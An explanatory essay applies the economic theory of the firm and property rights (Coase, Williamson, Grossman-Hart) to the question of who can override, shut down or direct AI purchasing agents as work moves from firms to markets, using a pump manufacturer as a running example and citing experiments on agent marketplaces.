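# Who holds residual control rights over AI agents when markets replace firm hierarchies

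## What is a residual control right, and what do firms have to do with it?

A residual control right is the right to decide what happens to an asset, or what an agent does, in situations that no contract or law has settled. The idea comes from the economics of the firm. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) distinguished specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. They defined the owner of an asset as whoever holds the residual rights over it. In a company, the shareholders hold these rights as a group and delegate them to a board, which passes most of them down to managers. A manager who tells an employee to switch tasks is exercising a small part of the shareholders' rights.

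AI agents make it less obvious who holds these rights. An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions for someone over several steps. A company can run agents in-house, under its own managers, or buy the same work from agents that other companies run, which may in turn make deals with further agents. In either case, someone has to decide what to do when an agent meets a situation nobody planned for, and someone has to be able to stop the agent. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from economists, who have spent nearly ninety years asking why companies manage some work internally and contract for the rest.

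### A manufacturer and its buyers

A manufacturer of water pumps might have a purchasing department of six people who order castings, motors and rubber seals. The head of purchasing reports to a director, who answers to the board. If the head wants a buyer to switch from motors to seals, the head can simply tell them to.

The manufacturer then replaces the department with its own buying agent. The manufacturer is now the agent's principal, the organisation the agent acts for, and also its deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its task and permissions. The developer is the AI company that trained the model the agent runs on. The agent also depends on platforms, which are services where agents act under access rules set by the operators. Here the platforms are an online marketplace for industrial parts and a payment network.

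A year later the manufacturer drops its own agent and signs with a procurement company. The company's buying agent takes the manufacturer's requirements and hires other agents to help meet them, one to book freight and another to check suppliers' certificates. The manufacturer is still a principal, since the buying agent acts for it, but the deployer is now the procurement company. A haulage broker deploys the freight agent, which acts for the broker and may run on a model from a different developer. When the buying agent and the freight agent settle a price for a delivery, they are engaged in agent-to-agent contracting, in which AI agents negotiate and carry out a deal with each other for different principals.

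Now a flood closes the factory that makes the seals. The usual seal is available elsewhere at three times the price. A cheaper one is available in a different rubber, which nobody at the manufacturer has tested with drinking water. The instructions for buying seals cover price ceilings and stock levels but not substitute materials. A buyer in the old department would have taken the question to the head of purchasing. When an agent does the buying, it is less clear who decides, especially if the agent is somebody else's.

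### Why have a purchasing department at all?

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that a workman inside a company changes departments because someone orders him to, whereas economists in the 1930s usually described an economy that runs itself, with resources following prices. If prices can coordinate production, why does anyone pay managers to do it? Production could be organized through the market in practice. In the Lancashire cotton industry, Coase noted, a weaver could rent power and shop-room and get looms and yarn on credit.

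Coase's answer was that using the market is costly. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Economists now call these transaction costs, a term that also covers finding a partner and checking and enforcing the deal. A firm replaces a long series of contracts with one, under which a worker agrees, for pay, to obey directions "within certain limits". The contract need only state those limits. Coase thought this most useful where the buyer of a service wants a long arrangement but cannot forecast what the work will be. The buyer cares a good deal which of several tasks gets done but does not yet know which to ask for, and the person doing the work may be indifferent between them.

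Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, turned this into a model that compares a sales contract, which fixes the task in advance, with an employment contract, which lets the employer pick the task later from an agreed range. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each month the manufacturer will need the buyer to chase either motors or seals, with equal odds, and doesn't know which when it signs. The right job is worth 100 to the manufacturer and the wrong one 40. The buyer needs 10 to make up for the effort of either job. A sales contract for chasing motors is worth 70 to the manufacturer on average, which leaves 60 for the two sides to share after subtracting that 10. Under an employment contract, the manufacturer can order the right job every month, so the two sides share 90 and both can be better off.

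A third possible job might be a month at a supplier's plant abroad, worth 110 to the manufacturer and costing the buyer 60. Once the wage is fixed, the manufacturer would order the trip every month, because it gets the extra 10 while the buyer bears the burden. The trip leaves only 50 to share, so both sides gain by ruling it out when they sign. The same calculation justifies the employer's authority and limits it, and Simon meant his model to derive both.

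Coase argued that the economy is not one giant firm because organising gets harder with size, and managers with more to direct make more mistakes. A firm grows until one more transaction costs as much to organise inside as it would outside. Inventions can shift that point in either direction. The telephone made it cheaper to run a business at a distance, which favours larger firms, but Coase added in a footnote that firms would shrink if it reduced the cost of using the market by more.

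### Markets, hybrids and hierarchies

*Why Law, Economics, and Organization?* (Williamson 2005) points out a gap in Coase's account. A firm can avoid searching for prices without making a part itself. It can place every order with one outside supplier and pay cost plus a margin. Any advantage that hierarchy (coordination by instruction inside an organisation) has over this arrangement must therefore come from something else. Williamson looked for it in what happens when a deal runs into trouble.

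In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) starts from two assumptions about people. The first is bounded rationality, which means that people try to act sensibly but can foresee and work out only so much, so every complex contract has gaps. The second is opportunism, which means that when the stakes are high, some people will go back on the spirit of a deal or distort the truth to improve their position. Williamson accepted that most people do what they say most of the time. The exceptions matter because they tend to occur just when a disturbance has exposed a gap in the contract.

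Williamson added asset specificity to these. An asset is specific when its owner cannot move it to another use or customer without losing value. Suppose a foundry cuts moulds that fit only this manufacturer's pumps. The moulds are a relationship-specific investment, one that loses much of its value if the relationship with one partner ends. Before the foundry cut the moulds, the manufacturer could have chosen among twenty foundries, but afterwards the two are more or less stuck with each other. Williamson called this change the Fundamental Transformation.

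The theory therefore predicts that standard goods will go through the market, and that hierarchy will have the advantage where investments are specific and disturbances likely. In between are hybrids, which are long-term contracts with extra support, such as penalties for breach, duties to share information, or arbitration. Hierarchy weakens incentives and brings bureaucracy, so for Williamson the firm is the last resort, after markets and hybrids have failed. By 2006 economists had run more than 800 empirical tests of the theory, and Williamson described the results as broadly corroborative. The tests give a lot of support to the theory's claim about which transactions end up inside firms, but only indirect evidence about who can stop whom within a firm.

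The more useful part of Williamson's theory here concerns the courts. The manufacturer can sue the foundry for delivering late, but if its own casting shop delivers late to its assembly shop, neither shop can sue the other. Courts routinely hear disputes between firms about price, delay and quality, but they usually leave the same disputes between divisions of one firm to its managers. Williamson calls this forbearance, and it means that "the firm is its own final court of ultimate appeal". A director can settle a dispute between purchasing and engineering over untested rubber the same afternoon, while a dispute with the procurement company over the same rubber may end up before a judge and be decided long after the seals have gone into pumps.

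An owner has trouble committing to use this power sparingly. Ideally, a manufacturer could buy its foundry, leave the foundry's managers alone, and intervene only when that made both better off. Williamson argues that nobody can enforce such a promise, because the new owner controls the accounts and can always claim that circumstances called for intervention. Grossman and Hart later built a formal model of how this affects each side's willingness to invest, and Hart extended it with John Moore.

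### Who decides what the contract left out

An incomplete contract does not specify what each party must do in every situation that may arise. In practice, all contracts are incomplete, or at least all complicated ones. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, illustrates the consequences with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The contract fixes quantity, price and quality, but the parties cannot list every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. The plant can ask for low-ash coal, but the mine can charge a high price for switching because buying coal from elsewhere would be expensive for the plant.

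Economists call this hold-up, which means demanding better terms from a partner who has already made a relationship-specific investment. Hart attributes the mine owner's leverage to the right to decide what kind of coal to dig. If the plant's owner buys the mine, that right passes to the plant's owner, who can then order low-ash coal and replace a mine manager who refuses.

Grossman and Hart give a simpler case. A publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book, and the contract doesn't provide for a second print run. New information then makes a second run profitable. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print it, so a printer who owns the press can refuse even if the publisher offers money.

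The same applies to the seals. While the manufacturer runs its own buying agent, it controls the agent's settings, budget and log-ins, and it chooses the rubber. Once it switches to the procurement company's agent, the procurement company makes that choice if the contract has no clause on substitute materials. The manufacturer can ask for the tested seal and offer to pay for it, but it will be in a weak bargaining position if it has already let its buyers go and connected its stock system to the outside agent.

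Ownership in this sense is never complete. Grossman and Hart give the example of a firm that cannot sell its machine without permission from the lender who holds it as collateral. An in-house AI agent is likely to be a more extreme case, because the manufacturer may own the settings and the purchasing records but rent the model from a developer and trade on a marketplace that a third company runs.

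### Control, profits and liability

The right to decide is different from the right to the profits. Economists call the right to the profits a residual claim, meaning a claim on whatever is left after everyone with a fixed entitlement has been paid. Owners often have both rights, but Hart and Moore (1990) point out in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* that the two need not go together. A firm can get part of another firm's profits by contract, provided that outsiders can verify what the profits are. It has to buy the other firm only if it wants control over the assets.

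How people are paid does not determine who holds residual control rights either. Grossman and Hart use the example of eighteenth-century shoemaking, much of which moved from workers' homes into factories. Workers could earn by the piece in both settings, but in the factories the machines belonged to the factory owner. Likewise, the procurement company might take a tenth of whatever its agent saves on seals or charge a flat monthly fee, but neither arrangement determines who gets to choose the rubber.

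Liability, the duty to pay for harm, is a separate matter. The manufacturer may owe its customers compensation for seals it never chose. The procurement company may have been able to stop the order and still have a clause that caps what it owes. An insurer can take on the whole cost without any say over the agent. The question "who is responsible for this agent?" is therefore ambiguous, because it can mean who could have stopped the agent or who has to pay.

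### Is an order any different from a purchase?

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that employers' power over employees is an illusion. On their view, an employer who asks a typist for a letter is in the same position as a shopper who asks a grocer for a tin of tuna. If the typist or grocer refuses, the employer or shopper can stop paying, and perhaps sue, but can't compel them to comply.

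If this is right, the manufacturer gives up nothing when it replaces its department with an outside agent, because its only power over the department was to end the relationship, and it has the same power over the agent.

This point has some merit. Hart recalls that he and Grossman also first tried to explain the difference between firms and contracts by the employer's authority, and ran into a problem. A contract might let a buyer choose any quantity at prices agreed in advance. The buyer would then have authority over the quantity, but nobody would say that it employs the seller.

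Hart and Moore reply that the difference lies in what each side keeps after the relationship ends. An employer who dismisses one worker keeps the machines, the files and the other workers, and can replace the person who left. A dissatisfied customer can "fire" only the entire supplier, including its owner, workers and assets. Because workers expect to bargain later with whoever controls access to the things they need for their work, they have reason to act partly in that person's interest. Hart and Moore credit the same 1972 article with the observation that a boss can shut employees out of the firm's assets, so their reply partly uses the article's own point against it.

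Grossman and Hart observe that an insurance agent who works as an insurer's employee does not own the client list, while an independent agent does. The manufacturer's equivalent of that list is the history of dealings with suppliers, the log-ins, and everything the buying agent has stored about what the manufacturer's pumps need. With an in-house agent, the manufacturer can replace the model and keep all of this. When it leaves the procurement company, it takes only what the contract allows. It also cannot drop the freight agent and keep the rest unless it bargained for that as a specific right.

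The reply seems to me-too cases of easy switching to add little, however.

When the manufacturer buys standard bolts from one of fifty sellers, no special assets are at stake and it loses almost nothing by switching, so Alchian and Demsetz are about right. At the other extreme, Hart concedes that buying the coal mine would gain the power plant little if nobody else could do the mine manager's job, because the manager could then hold out for a huge raise. The same would be true of a manufacturer that owned everything except the one AI model able to do its purchasing. Forbearance also separates orders from purchases, regardless of who owns the assets, because the foundry can take the manufacturer to court over a decision it dislikes and the casting shop cannot.

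Hart notes that Coase and Williamson put authority over people at the centre of the firm, while the property-rights theory puts control over non-human assets there. AI agents blur this distinction, because a buying agent does the work of a person and is also a thing that somebody owns or rents. Coase remarked that a labour contract with no limits on the employer's powers would amount to voluntary slavery, and cited a legal authority for the view that it would be void. No comparable rule protects software, so on paper whoever holds the residual rights over an agent can have more complete control than any employer has over a human buyer. They may not know enough to use that control, however. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled this problem in 1997 as the gap between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision.

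### Overriding, shutting down and leaving

Suppose the buying agent has ordered the untested seals. An override right is the right to change or reverse an agent's decision while the agent keeps running. Someone with that right can cancel the order and have the agent buy the expensive seals instead, while it continues buying motors.

A shutdown right is the right to stop an agent from acting. Using it prevents the next bad order, but it also stops the motors, and it does not by itself undo what the agent has already done. If the supplier has already accepted the order for seals, somebody may still have to pay for them. Someone who can shut an agent down may also be unable to correct it. The marketplace, for example, can block the agent's account but is in no position to choose the rubber for the seals.

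Ending a contract with the agent's deployer is different from both. The manufacturer stops being a customer, perhaps after a notice period, and the procurement company's agent keeps working for its other customers. A shopper has the same power over a grocer. Almost anyone who buys a service has this power in some form, so it is easy to mistake for control over the agent.

In the old purchasing department, one manager could reverse an order and suspend or dismiss a buyer. When the manufacturer uses a procurement company instead, those powers are split. The manufacturer can leave the procurement company, and the procurement company can override its buying agent or shut it down. Neither of them runs the freight agent, which belongs to the haulage broker. If the procurement company switches off the buying agent on Friday night, the freight agent may still send a lorry for the seals on Saturday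 morning.

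## Will AI agents move business from firms to markets?

When the pump manufacturer closed its purchasing department and signed with a procurement company, it replaced a chain of command with a contract. If most companies do something similar, who can stop an AI agent will depend mainly on contracts and platform rules. If they run their agents in-house instead, the chain of command from shareholders to board to managers will remain, with the agents at the bottom. Economists disagree about which to expect, although nearly all start from Coase.

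### The case for markets

In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that transaction costs are largely the cost of human work, which AI agents could do very cheaply. A buyer at the manufacturer might ask four suppliers for a quote on seals, while an agent could ask four hundred and negotiate with all of them at once. An agent could also start much earlier. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that begins negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027.

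The chapter predicts "significant shifts" in what firms make themselves and what they buy once agents can do all this well. It does not say that firms will shrink, though it is easy to read it that way. Most of the chapter is about consumers.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect new frictions, including congestion. If AI makes it nearly free to send a tailored job application, employers get far more applications and find it harder to pick the right person. The same would happen to a seal supplier that received an enquiry from every pump maker's agent every morning. Some website owners can already charge for automated visits through "pay-per-crawl", a feature from the network company Cloudflare, and Shahidi and colleagues expect more charges of this sort.

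Sellers may also create friction by making their prices harder to compare in response to capable buying agents. Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the arrival of the internet, although many economists had predicted that it would eliminate them. Agents could even widen these differences, because an agent with precise information about its principal's preferences will find fewer acceptable substitutes.

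Congestion is worst when everyone wants the same thing. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), existing protocols for agents determine whether an agent can reach a resource, whether it can pay, and whether it is who it claims to be. They don't determine who gets the resource when many agents want it. After the flood at the seal factory, every pump maker's agent would try to buy the same remaining stock. If two plants in the same firm were short of seals, a director would decide which plant got them.

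### The case for bigger firms

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask why one big firm doesn't produce everything. The standard answers depend on human limits. People can pass on only so much of what they know, and most would rather not work, so someone has to supervise them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can in principle give them goals that leave no reason to shirk. If those limits keep firms small, AI agents may allow firms to grow.

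Hadfield and Koh see two ways agents could make firms in existing industries larger. First, a firm can use the data its agents generate to improve them, then copy each improvement to every agent it runs, so a firm with more agents improves faster. Second, agents could make it cheaper for one firm to maintain unrelated skills, which would favour firms that operate in many markets. In a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, firms can merge or split as these costs change. As the cost of holding varied capabilities falls and different markets come to value similar ones, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few very broad ones. If the real economy works this way, a few years of stable firm sizes would be weak evidence that no change is coming.

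On this view, the manufacturer might run its own buying agent instead of signing with the procurement company, then take on freight, certificate checks and perhaps casting.

The assumption about shirking is the weak point. Hadfield and Koh themselves stress that designers cannot specify everything they want from an agent, just as two companies cannot write a complete contract, so designers cannot be sure what the agent is pursuing. A firm full of agents would still need supervision, perhaps of a new kind. If a thousand copies of one agent share a blind spot about rubber, their mistakes will not cancel out. Hadfield and Koh pose all this as questions for economists and add that large firms need not have market power or harm consumers.

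### Which cost falls faster

Each argument can be right about one side of the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manufacturer needs a couple of dozen support activities, from buying seals to booking freight. Organising the first in-house costs 10 a month, the second 20, the third 30 and so on, because managers make more mistakes as they take on more. An outside supplier charges what the work itself would cost in-house, but searching, negotiating and checking add 60 a month for each activity. The manufacturer keeps an activity in-house as long as organising it costs no more than arranging to buy it.

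| Effect of agents | Cost of organising the nth activity in-house | Cost of buying any activity | Activities kept in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 10n | 60 | 6 |
| Market costs halve | 10n | 30 | 3 |
| In-house costs halve | 5n | 60 | 12 |
| Both halve | 5n | 30 | 6 |
| Market costs halve, in-house costs fall by three quarters | 2.5n | 30 | 12 |

Coordination gets cheaper in every row after the first, but the firm may halve, double or stay the same size. We therefore can't predict the boundary between firms and markets just from knowing that agents make markets cheaper to use.

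The effect also depends on which market costs fall. Suppose that 20 of the 60 goes on searching and negotiating, and 40 on checking the work and settling who answers for it. If agents made searching and negotiating free and changed nothing else, the cost of buying would fall to 40 and the firm would keep four activities. But if they also halved the cost of organising in-house, the firm would keep eight, so it would have grown despite the fall in market costs.

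The arithmetic leaves out hold-up, which easier search does little to prevent. An agent can find twenty other foundries in a second, but none of them will have the manufacturer's moulds.

### Who would sign the contract?

Agents might help with hold-up in a different way, by writing much longer contracts, which would leave less for residual control rights to decide.

Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on Hadfield and Koh, gives the example of a car maker that needs a part whose design may have to change over time. In principle, AI agents could negotiate a contract detailed enough for the car maker to buy the part from an independent supplier. But Bryan asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract covering more contingencies than any human could understand, and whether a person who had to sign it should be liable for terms they cannot read.

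Bryan ranks five obstacles to using an agent, from easiest to hardest. The principal must explain the task, get the agent to attempt it, and make sure it can still succeed once other people and agents respond. The agent then needs information and help from others. Finally, partners, vendors, customers and regulators must permit it to act. Bryan assumes for the sake of argument that the first two obstacles are solved, and still expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their abilities, perhaps by many years.

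The car maker's agent faces problems inside the firm. It needs to know how much a new part would help, and workers may have reasons to hide that. Its choice will also affect people's careers, so they will try to influence it. Outside the firm, a supplier has to know that the agent really represents the car maker.

Bryan draws a comparison with a farmer in 1885, who could have foreseen electric light in the kitchen and a motor car for trips to market. The tractor and the electric water pump mattered much more, but they needed new ploughs, dealers, mechanics, grain silos and larger farms, and many of the benefits had still not arrived thirty years later. This is only an analogy, and software spreads faster than tractors. Bryan says chatbots spread very quickly because a worker could try one without the organisation having to change anything.

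The need for permission probably favours in-house agents, at least early on. No vendor or regulator has to approve an agent that moves stock between a manufacturer's own warehouses. Once the agent makes commitments to other companies, several of them may have to agree to deal with it.

### The headless firm

The boldest prediction that firms will shrink comes from *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026). In software, "headless" means that what the user sees is separate from the system that does the work. The paper describes a structure shaped like an hourglass. At the top, a manager states what is needed through a single interface. At the bottom, many small specialist agents compete to do it. Between them, a thin layer of shared protocols passes on requests, enforces policies and checks results.

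Part of the saving comes from having fewer connections to maintain. If twenty specialists each need a custom link to every other, somebody has to look after 190 links, whereas if each connects once to a common standard there are only twenty. Checking the work is harder to make cheap. For a task that involves k specialists, Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking as

b·k^γ + d·q·k²

where b and d are constants. The first term covers checks on each specialist's own work, and it grows slowly if the same tests can serve many tasks, which means that γ is below 1. The second covers checks that the specialists' results fit together, and q is the share of them whose results must agree. Take nine specialists, set b and d to 1 and γ to a half. If nothing has to fit together, checking costs 3. If a third of the results must agree, it costs 30.

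The hourglass suits some industries better than others, partly because some products, such as pumps, have many parts that must fit together. Klein and Wieczorek expect firms to break up where knowledge goes out of date quickly, as in law, medicine, compliance and software, because an outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up across hundreds of clients. They expect AI to produce larger firms in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing. By their account, the pump manufacturer is therefore a poor candidate for going headless, though its legal department might be a good one.

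Even where firms do break up, the resulting market may be unequal. Klein and Wieczorek predict a few massive coordinators and a long tail of tiny specialists, and they warn that a coordinator controlling identity, routing, reputation or prices could become a gatekeeper. They call this hourglass "economically inevitable", but their model supports it only if γ is below 1, which they assume rather than show. They also disclose that they founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

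### Work can leave while accountability stays

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, accept that agents make it cheaper to assemble work from outside suppliers, but they argue that a firm has two boundaries that need not move together. The interface boundary is where someone requests work and a system routes it. The accountability boundary is where evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility are located.

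Whether a firm can outsource accountability along with the work depends on how much effort it takes to verify the result and whether someone else can take responsibility for it. Figures extracted from standard documents are easy to check, and a supplier can guarantee their accuracy, so a firm can buy the extraction as a component. In an audit, an outside agent can fetch invoices and flag anomalies, but the auditor's conclusion is worthless without an evidence trail and a professional who signs it.

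Hydari and Muzaffar also apply this to purchasing. A company can buy a risk score for a supplier from outside, since anyone can compare the score with the data behind it, but named people or committees have to defend the decision to approve the supplier. They cite descriptions of Walmart's automated supplier negotiations, in which the system bargains within limits and Walmart keeps control over those limits, when to bring in a person, and approval.

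An outside agent could therefore rank seal suppliers for the manufacturer while one of the manufacturer's own engineers still approved the rubber. But the company that answers for a decision may not be the one that controls it. Suppose someone at the procurement company once instructed the buying agent to accept "equivalent" materials whenever a delivery slips by two weeks. That instruction is now the manufacturer's policy on rubber for drinking water, and nobody at the manufacturer has seen it. Hydari and Muzaffar call the accumulated work of finding, testing and taking ownership of such instructions "rule debt". In Grossman and Hart's terms, whoever wrote the instruction exercised a residual control right, quite possibly without noticing.

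Hydari and Muzaffar, like Klein and Wieczorek, treat the cost of checking as decisive, but the two pairs disagree about responsibility. Klein and Wieczorek expect some mid-sized firms to survive as "trust boutiques" that sell accountability for work done by agents. Hydari and Muzaffar think responsibility often cannot be sold, because law or professional rules attach it to a particular role. A lawyer, for example, is responsible for a filed brief no matter who found the citations. The manufacturer's case seems to fall between these views. The manufacturer could get the procurement company to cover its losses, but its customers would still want to know why it fitted untested seals.

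Hydari and Muzaffar describe their cases as illustrations and have not tested their propositions. Researchers could test them by comparing how firms buy services before and after a change in liability rules.

*Going Headless?* (2026), a companion article by the same pair, explains why shared protocols may still leave power with a few companies. A protocol specifies how an agent calls an outside tool, but the company that runs the agent decides which tool it tries first and can build its own substitute. In 2023 the software company Wolfram offered a plugin for OpenAI's ChatGPT, and OpenAI later ended the plugin programme unilaterally.

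### What agents do when they trade

Experiments on agents trading with each other bear on one part of this argument, whether agents can use markets well enough to lower market costs.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, is the most detailed study. They built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, and all the data were invented. An order had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements. For example, a customer who wanted a certain dish and outdoor seating got no value from a restaurant without outdoor seating, but still had to pay. They calculated the total value customers got minus the prices they paid,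 averaged over five runs.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best achievable total when the system gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. The leading commercial models did worse when agents had to search for themselves, but still better than picking either a random restaurant or the cheapest one among those with the right dishes.

Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred cut customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. They also tended to take the first offer that arrived, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a good one. These results cast some doubt on the idea of an agent that gets the best deal out of four hundred suppliers. But Bansal and colleagues suspect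 that their own design contributed to the drop in gains when there were more results, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be out of date.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of the company's employees in a Slack channel, without returning to them for approval or advice once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and carried out the exchanges from one. VPN Central's report *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* counts 69 employees, more than 500 items, and 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Where stronger and weaker models traded in the same market, sellers using the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item and buyers using it paid $2.45 less, on deals that averaged a little over $21. Participants did not clearly notice when they had the weaker model.

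*Project Deal* shows that agents can close ordinary deals without supervision, but its market operated inside a single firm, which employed all the participants, supplied all the models and ran the channel.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares AI agents with human subjects in markets where customers must rely on experts who know more than they do. The agents traded more often than people did, but their trade was much more concentrated. In some conditions, customers' agents kept going back to experts even when they would have earned more by staying out of the market. A customer controls an outside supplier mainly through the threat to leave, and these agents often failed to use it.

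None of these experiments offers a choice between buying work and doing it in-house. *Diagon* (2026) comes closer by comparing agents that can trade the tasks they receive with agents that each do their own. But this comparison measures only the gains and losses from trade, because an agent doing its own work is not a firm with managers, owners and staff.

### How much is measured, and how much is forecast

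The measurements above show how agents behave once they are in a market. The movement of business from firms to markets and the growth of giant firms are both forecasts. Klein and Wieczorek say they have not tested their prediction against firm-size data over time. As early signs, they note that new tools take little effort to connect through a shared protocol and that users can swap one specialist agent for another. Both suggest that market costs are falling, but without a matching figure for costs inside firms, they don't show which way the boundary between firms and markets is moving.

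Headcount would be a misleading measure of whether AI agents are moving business from firms to markets. A manufacturer that replaces six buyers has six fewer employees whether it uses its own agent or a procurement company. Its boundary stays the same if it uses its own agent, but hiring the procurement company hands over control of the buying. Klein and Wieczorek cite WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees and over 450 million users when Facebook bought it in 2014, as an early sign of how much a small firm can do. Better evidence would be the share of a company's costs spent on services from other companies, together with a record of who deploys the agents that do its work.

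### Three outcomes to keep apart

The agents may all work inside one firm. The manufacturer runs its buying agent itself, and a manager can cancel an order for untested seals without asking anyone outside the firm. If Hadfield and Koh are right about scale and breadth, a few very large companies might run most agents this way. Human managers would keep their formal authority over the agents, but fewer boards would oversee those managers.

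Companies may instead rent agents from a few large suppliers, which would then write the rules for everyone's agents. The arrangement would still resemble a market, since the manufacturer pays a bill and can in theory go elsewhere. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. Bowling-shoe agents are convenient and work well with the platform's systems, but they may steer users towards what suits the platform and are hard to take elsewhere. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a response to that chapter, Rothschild adds that platforms can protect their position by restricting which outside agents their own may communicate with, which keeps switching difficult even if the technology has made communication very easy.

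Agents may instead contract with each other in open markets, each working for its own principal and free to deal with any other. Rothschild thinks consumers will probably come to use agents they control themselves, but that a truly open market would need new ways to guarantee quality, trust and safety. The right to stop agents is spread most widely in this kind of market. During the rush for seals, each pump maker could call off only its own agent, so none could halt the rush.

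## How does the right to override an agent affect who invests in it?

The property-rights theory of the firm predicts that the amount of work put into preparing an AI agent depends on who can override it later, when something goes wrong. Before a buying agent is much use to a pump manufacturer, the manufacturer has to write down which rubbers suit drinking water and tidy up years of stock records. The procurement company has to teach the agent how pump parts differ from everything else it buys. Both jobs cost money long before anyone knows what will go wrong.

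### Investment, surprise, bargaining

Grossman and Hart model a relationship between two firms over two dates. At the first date, the managers sign a contract and then each makes an investment that pays off mainly within the relationship. At the second, something happens that the contract didn't cover, the managers decide what to do with the assets, and both collect their benefits.

The contract cannot specify the investments, because they are too complex to describe or consist of effort that no court could verify. A judge can check that the procurement company assigned two engineers to the job, but not how much thought they gave to rubber. The contract also cannot list the right use of the assets in every event. It can only allocate control and set a payment. Grossman and Hart show that if a contract could specify how to use the assets, both sides would invest the right amount whoever owned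 them, so ownership wouldn't matter.

Once the flood has closed the seal factory, the choice between the tested rubber and the untested one is simple enough to negotiate over. Grossman and Hart assume that both sides know the same facts and can bargain at no cost, so the two sides always agree on whatever is best for them together. Control therefore doesn't affect which rubber they choose. It affects who pays whom, because it determines each side's fallback, meaning what that side would get if the talks failed.

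If the two sides split the gains from agreement equally, each receives

own fallback + ½ × (joint value − both fallbacks)

If an investment leaves the other side's fallback unchanged, the investor therefore gets back half of what it adds to joint value, plus half of what it adds to the investor's own fallback. The investor gets the full return if the investment is worth just as much without the other side, but only half if it is worth nothing without them, and in that case may not invest. The fallback affects the investor's return even though talks never fail in the model.

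### An example with two investments

In a hypothetical example, the manufacturer can spend 4 on its records and instructions, which adds 6 to the joint value of the arrangement. The procurement company can spend 3 on teaching the agent about pumps, which adds 4. Control means the right to override the agent in situations the contract doesn't cover, and the settings and log-ins needed to do so.

If the manufacturer and the procurement company fall out, the outcome depends on who has control. A manufacturer with control can keep the agent running with someone else's help and save 4 of its 6. If the procurement company has control, it can take the improved agent to other pump makers and save 3 of its 4. The side without control saves nothing, because its work is built into an agent it can't direct.

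With control, the manufacturer gets its fallback of 4 plus half of the remaining 2, for a total of 5. That is more than the investment's cost of 4, so it invests. Without control, it gets half of 6, which is 3, so it doesn't. The procurement company gets 3.5 with control, which covers its cost of 3, but only 2 without control.

| Who has control | Manufacturer's return on spending 4 | Procurement company's return on spending 3 | Who invests | Joint value after costs |
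|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 5 | 2 | Manufacturer | 2 |
| Procurement company | 3 | 3.5 | Procurement company | 1 |
| Both, each with a veto | 3 | 2 | Neither | 0 |

The best outcome would be for both companies to invest, for a total of 3, but no allocation of control achieves that. Manufacturer control is the best of the three allocations, and both companies have reason to agree to it when they sign, because each gains 1, compared with 0.5 if the procurement company has control.

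Which company should have control depends on the net gain from each company's investment. If the manufacturer's work added only 4.5, it would still invest when it had control, but the net gain would be only 0.5, so the procurement company should have control instead. The calculation does not include how carefully each company would supervise the agent.

Control can also lead to too much investment. Suppose the manufacturer could spend 4 on a system for running the agent without its partner, which would add 3 to joint value but 6 to the manufacturer's fallback. It would get back 4.5, so it would invest, leaving the pair worse off by 1. Grossman and Hart allow for this, but Hart and Moore rule it out by assuming that an investment is always worth at least as much when more people and assets are available to work with it.

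Grossman and Hart take their main evidence from the ownership of client lists in American insurance. They predict that insurance agents, not insurers, will own the list where renewals depend heavily on the agent's effort, as with car or fire insurance. Whole-life customers are likely to stay even without much effort from the agent. In figures from the 1970s and 1980s, agents who owned their lists generated about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance but about 12% in life insurance. This pattern fits the prediction, though other differences between the two businesses could also produce it. In *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, a survey of the theory's applications to international trade, Antràs describes the empirical work in that field as "suggestive".

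### Why the theory dislikes vetoes

AI agents usually involve more than two companies, and Hart and Moore's version of the model can handle any number. In their example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one tycoon, and only aboard a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to split the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon. The chef's third would be 80, which is less than the 100 it costs to learn the cuisine, so the chef doesn't learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and tycoon can replace the skipper with any other, so the chef gets half, or 120, and learning the cuisine is worthwhile.

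The tycoon in this example invests nothing. Hart and Moore conclude that an indispensable person should own the asset, even if that person's own effort makes no difference.

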